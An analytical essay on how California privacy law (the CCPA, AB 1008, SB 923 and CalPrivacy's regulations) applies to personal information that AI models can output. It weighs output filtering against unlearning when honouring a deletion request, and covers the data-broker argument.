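Counting bits could help a court that wanted to disregard information the user had just typed, because it shows where an output came from. If the prompt or a web search supplied Doe's address, the output is not evidence that the weights contain it. If the prompt contained only her name and the search tool was off, a correct address is strong evidence that the weights contain it, unless the address was easy to guess.

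The EDPB's test determines whether a whole model is anonymous, but a Californian who makes a request under the CCPA is asking about her own data. A study's finding that a model reproduced 14% of the details tested, or almost none, doesn't show whether the model contains hers. The developer is much better placed to find out, because it has the weights and the training data.

The largest difference from the GDPR is that the CCPA exempts publicly available information. Nolte and colleagues stress that the GDPR still protects personal data after someone publishes them. In California, much of what a model is most likely to memorise, such as a celebrity's birthday or an official's office number, may be exempt because it appears on so many public pages.

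## What must a company do when someone asks for deletion?

If a model can output someone's personal information and no exemption applies, the CCPA's right to delete can cover that information. Neither the CCPA nor AB 1008 settles whether the company must then change the model's weights or only stop the system from giving the information out.

### The answer from Assembly staff

Assembly staff gave an answer in their floor analysis of 31 August 2024, which CalMatters (2024) reproduces. They relied on the words "capable of outputting" and on a dictionary. Merriam-Webster defines information as "the communication or reception of knowledge or intelligence", so staff reasoned that a system unable to communicate personal information doesn't contain any. A company can therefore comply with a deletion request by preventing its system from outputting that person's information. Staff listed four ways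 to do this:

- filtering what goes into the system and what comes out;
- excluding the person's information from the training data;
- fine-tuning the model so that it stops outputting the information;
- directly changing the model's parameters (its weights).

This answered the industry's complaint that developers cannot delete anything from a model, but only by giving deletion a narrower meaning than usual, in which information can be hidden without being removed.

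The methods also differ in what they achieve. A filter leaves the weights unchanged. Excluding someone's data from training helps only with the next model, because the current one has already learned from it. Fine-tuning and direct changes do alter the weights, but the model may still contain a phone number that it has only learned not to output. Staff supported the list with posts by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic on content moderation, training data, fine-tuning and the inner workings of a model. The posts show that the techniques exist, but they are not tests of whether a developer can remove one person's details.

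The dictionary argument seems inconsistent with another passage in the same analysis, where staff wrote that encrypted files count as containing personal information even when a person can't immediately read it. An encrypted file communicates nothing to someone without the key, so it is hard to see why weights behind a filter should be treated differently. The better argument for the staff's conclusion is that legislators applied the condition "capable of outputting" to AI systems but not to encrypted files.

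A court may consult a floor analysis when a statute is ambiguous, but doesn't have to follow it. This one is also weak evidence of what senators intended. It records the Senate's 30 August vote, so staff must have finished it afterward.

CalPrivacy's regulations also make it harder for a company to rely on a filter. Under section 7022, a business complies with a deletion request by permanently erasing the information from its existing systems (except archives and backups), deidentifying it or aggregating it. A filter doesn't erase, deidentify or aggregate anything in the model's weights. The company would have to argue, in line with the staff's theory, that no personal information is left to erase once the filter is in place.

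In 2026, staff of the same committee took a stricter view of deletion in another context. Business groups wanted companies to be able to comply by opting the consumer out of most uses of her data and keeping the minimum needed to honour her request. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923* (2026) rejects the idea: "Deleting personal information is not the same as not sharing or selling the information." Staff were thinking of data brokers and retailers, not chatbots, but a developer that relies on a filter does something similar, since it keeps the information and promises not to disclose it.

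### Filters and published weights

Suppose Jane Doe asks a developer to delete her phone number, and the developer blocks any answer that contains those ten digits. A user who asks for the number gets a refusal, but another user gets it by asking for it spelled out in words or backwards. The system can still output the number, so the company has failed even the staff's test. Neither AB 1008 nor the floor analysis specifies how many such workarounds a filter must block.

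A filter is also separate from the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter, and the developer can't recall the copies. The CCPA requires a business to notify third parties to whom it "sold or shared" the information, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But "sharing" in the Act concerns targeted advertising, and giving weights away may not be a sale, so a developer that does this might not have to notify anyone. A developer that licenses weights for a fee has a weaker argument that it doesn't have to notify the recipients.

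Francis and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that a company has to keep personal information to screen for it. The developer can't block Doe's number without some record of it. It could store a hash (a scrambled code that the filter compares with each answer), but there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer can hash them one by one until it finds a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation makes this much harder for anyone who steals the list, but the company has the key and could still recover the number.

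### Changing the weights

The alternative to suppression is unlearning, which Francis and colleagues described in 2024 as at an early stage. Unlearning is difficult partly because it is hard to prove, since a model that refuses to give Doe's number may have lost it or may only have learned to refuse.

A developer can tell them apart by checking the model's probabilities. If the developer bypasses the refusal and finds that the model still assigns Doe's number a probability of 1/2, nearly all of the information is still in the weights. The probability can also end up too low. If fine-tuning has taught the model to avoid Doe's number, someone with the weights could in principle find it by looking for a number with an unusually low probability. After successful unlearning, the model would assign Doe's number about the same probability as any other number.

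Retraining from scratch without Doe's data avoids this problem if the developer finds every copy. But the CCPA gives a business 45 days to answer a request, with one 45-day extension, and no developer is likely to retrain a large model for one person in that time. It is more practical to filter now and leave Doe's data out of the next model. This combines two of the staff's methods, but the old weights would still contain the information for as long as the company kept them.

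In 2024, according to Francis and colleagues, OpenAI let people ask it to suppress their personal data in ChatGPT's outputs, through a form called "Remove your personal data from ChatGPT model outputs". They thought suppression could be enough if personal information exists only in a system's training data, inputs and outputs, but not necessarily if it exists in the model.

Deletion is simpler when the information comes from a search tool. If a chatbot looks up Doe's number in a document the company stores, the company can delete the document. Francis and colleagues noted growing interest in designs that keep knowledge outside the core model, which would make more deletion requests easier to fulfill.

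### The data-broker argument

The August analysis also expanded on Bauer-Kahan's warning that a company could sell people's data by selling access to a model trained on it. Staff imagined tools that would store personal information in a language model and extract it after the sale. They argued that without AB 1008, the seller might not have to register as a data broker.

Registration brings other duties. Under a separate law, the Delete Act, Californians can use a state platform called DROP to send a single deletion request to every registered broker. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to honour these requests and check the platform every 45 days. A new law, AB 883, shortens the interval to 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). *From Legislation to Reality Previewing Automated Delete Requests*, a presentation on the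 Delete Act, explains that brokers must also disclose whether they sell personal information to developers of generative AI.

The Delete Act uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, as Mahoney noted in a July 2026 memo, so AB 1008 changed what both laws cover. She also mentioned a case that CalPrivacy brought against a broker for selling lists of people with Alzheimer's disease. A broker that put such a list into a model and charged customers to query it would be doing what staff feared.

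It is less clear what the argument means for an ordinary chatbot company. A data broker is a business that "knowingly collects and sells" the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. A developer that sells subscriptions to a chatbot able to recite strangers' addresses might seem to fit that definition. Its best defence is that it doesn't do this "knowingly", because it sells a general-purpose tool and probably doesn't know whose addresses the tool can recite. That defence weakens each time someone tells the company about an address the chatbot has recited.

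### What SB 923 changes

Until the end of 2026, these deletion rules matter mainly to a chatbot's own users, because the right to delete doesn't yet cover information a company gets from other sources, such as scraped pages.

SB 923 removes that limit from 1 January 2027. Newsom signed the bill on 27 September 2026, and its sponsor, CalPrivacy, announced the signing the same day in *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026). The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, also requires a company that operates only online to offer a web form or similar method for requests, instead of just an email address.

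For information from other sources, a business complies if it keeps only a record of the request and the minimum data needed to keep the information deleted. CalPrivacy calls this a suppression list. It suits a retailer that buys customer data every month and needs to know whom to leave out, and would also suit a developer that scrapes the web again for its next model.

A developer could argue that a chatbot filter's list of blocked phone numbers is a kind of suppression list, which the rule permits. That would probably justify keeping the number in the filter, but it wouldn't show that the filter is enough, because the rule assumes that the business has deleted the information from its records and wants to keep it deleted. SB 923 leaves open whether a model's weights are among a company's "records."

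The bill seems to have been written without AI models in mind. Its findings concern businesses that buy data from third parties to make decisions about consumers. The privacy committee's analysis mentions AI only in passing, in a list of organisations outside the CCPA and in a quotation about cyberattacks. The bill's wording still covers AI developers, because scraping a page about someone collects information about her.

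### Two requests

Suppose Doe tells a chatbot her address and a health condition, and the company trains its next model on the conversation. The company got this information from Doe herself, so the right to delete already covers it, and SB 923 doesn't change that.

Since Doe didn't restrict the audience, the company might invoke the exemption for information that a consumer disclosed to someone who then made it available. But the company would be relying on its own model's disclosure to strangers, and the same reasoning would exempt most of what customers tell businesses. Mahoney notes that people share information with companies hundreds of times a day and rarely get a real chance to restrict it.

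The Act also lists eight exceptions to deletion. For example, a company may keep information that it reasonably needs for "solely internal uses" in line with the consumer's expectations. This might cover some testing on old conversations if users knew about it, but a model that answers the public is not an internal use. The exception for providing a service that the consumer requested doesn't apply either, because a chatbot can serve Doe without having her address in its weights.

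The company must delete the person's conversation and any copies in its training files, and tell its contractors to do the same. If the model can output her address, the company must at least suppress the address, and on the stricter reading it must change the model's weights. If the model retained nothing about her, neither reading requires the company to change the model.

Suppose hackers steal Doe's address from a shop and post it online, and a developer scrapes the page. If she asks for deletion in December 2026, the developer can refuse because it didn't collect the address from her, but it can't refuse on that ground if she asks in January 2027. The new text has no cut-off date for when the business collected the information, so it appears to cover pages scraped years earlier.

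The developer would next argue that it had a "reasonable basis to believe" that the address was lawfully public. Mahoney complains that this wording lets businesses escape the CCPA by merely asserting a belief, and the failed bill SB 435 would have removed it. Still, the word "reasonable" should limit this defense. A developer that scrapes billions of pages without looking at them has formed no belief about any particular page, and once Doe shows that the address came from a theft, the developer can hardly keep believing that it was lawfully public.

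A developer would be most likely to try the free speech exception, which would be stronger for a politician's past statements than for a private person's stolen address. The research exception requires the consumer's informed consent, which a scraper won't have. If no exception applies, the developer must delete the address from its stored pages and training files, but it may keep enough information to exclude the address from the next scrape. It has the same choice about the model as in the first case. Doe may also have to give the developer her address and proof of her identity so that it knows what to delete.

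An access request would cover the scraped address even before 2027, but Doe couldn't tell from a copy of the training text whether the model can repeat the address. If the chatbot gives a wrong address for her, a correction request may require more than a filter, because blocking the wrong address doesn't supply the right one.

If the developer refuses, Doe can complain to CalPrivacy or the Attorney General. She can't sue under SB 923. According to WilmerHale, the session's AI and privacy laws created only one new private right to sue, which concerns children harmed by companion chatbots. The developer doesn't have to tell Doe where to complain. CalPrivacy proposed such a requirement in its latest regulations but later dropped it.

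### What regulators have done

Those regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and they contain much less about AI than the draft that CalPrivacy's staff cited when they recommended supporting AB 1008. The agency explains the cuts in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*:

| Subject | March 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of AI training | Consumers could refuse, in some situations, to let a business train automated decision-making technology on their information | No opt-out for training; the right concerns the use of such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending |
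| Risk assessments | Required for large language models trained on personal information | Training triggers an assessment only for specified technologies and intended uses; no mention of generative models |

The final rules also cover only technology that makes decisions without human involvement. Businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, and the first risk-assessment submissions are due by 1 April 2028, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). A developer that trains a general-purpose chatbot may therefore not need a risk assessment for the training itself, although other activities, such as selling personal information, could still require one.

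CalPrivacy said that it narrowed the rules to simplify compliance "at this time" and that it might revisit some of the definitions. It also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, reasoning that the CCPA may apply to personal information processed by AI whether or not the rules mention it. In the same document, the agency acknowledged AB 1008 but said that the change did not affect the substance of the rules, which fits its view that AB 1008 only restated existing law. As a result, developers got no instructions on how to delete someone's information from a model.

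CalPrivacy dropped a proposed rule that would have required businesses to ensure that information they deleted stayed deleted. Without such a rule, a developer could delete Doe's address from its files and then scrape it again. SB 923 partly fills this gap for information from third parties, because the business may keep only what it needs to avoid collecting the deleted information again.

In January 2025, California's Attorney General issued a legal advisory on AI that cited AB 1008 as confirmation that the CCPA's protections apply to personal information in AI systems capable of outputting it. The advisory restates the statute and does not specify whether a company must remove the information from the model (unlearning) or may only block it from the outputs (suppression).

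In 2026, legislators considered more specific rights in AB 2169, a bill by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal. It would have let people ask companies that make AI models available for a copy of their prompts, conversation histories and files, and of anything the model had inferred about them from those conversations. The companies would have had five business days to respond. Lowenthal modelled the bill on a Utah law, and his main aim was to help people move between social media platforms, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2169* (2026).

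AB 2169 would have added little to the right to delete. The text in CalMatters' *AB 2169* (2026) requires social media companies, but not AI companies, to permanently delete data. The bill's right to a copy covered what users had told a model, so it wouldn't have helped someone whose address a developer had scraped. The privacy committee passed the bill 8–2 in April, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it back on 14 May 2026.
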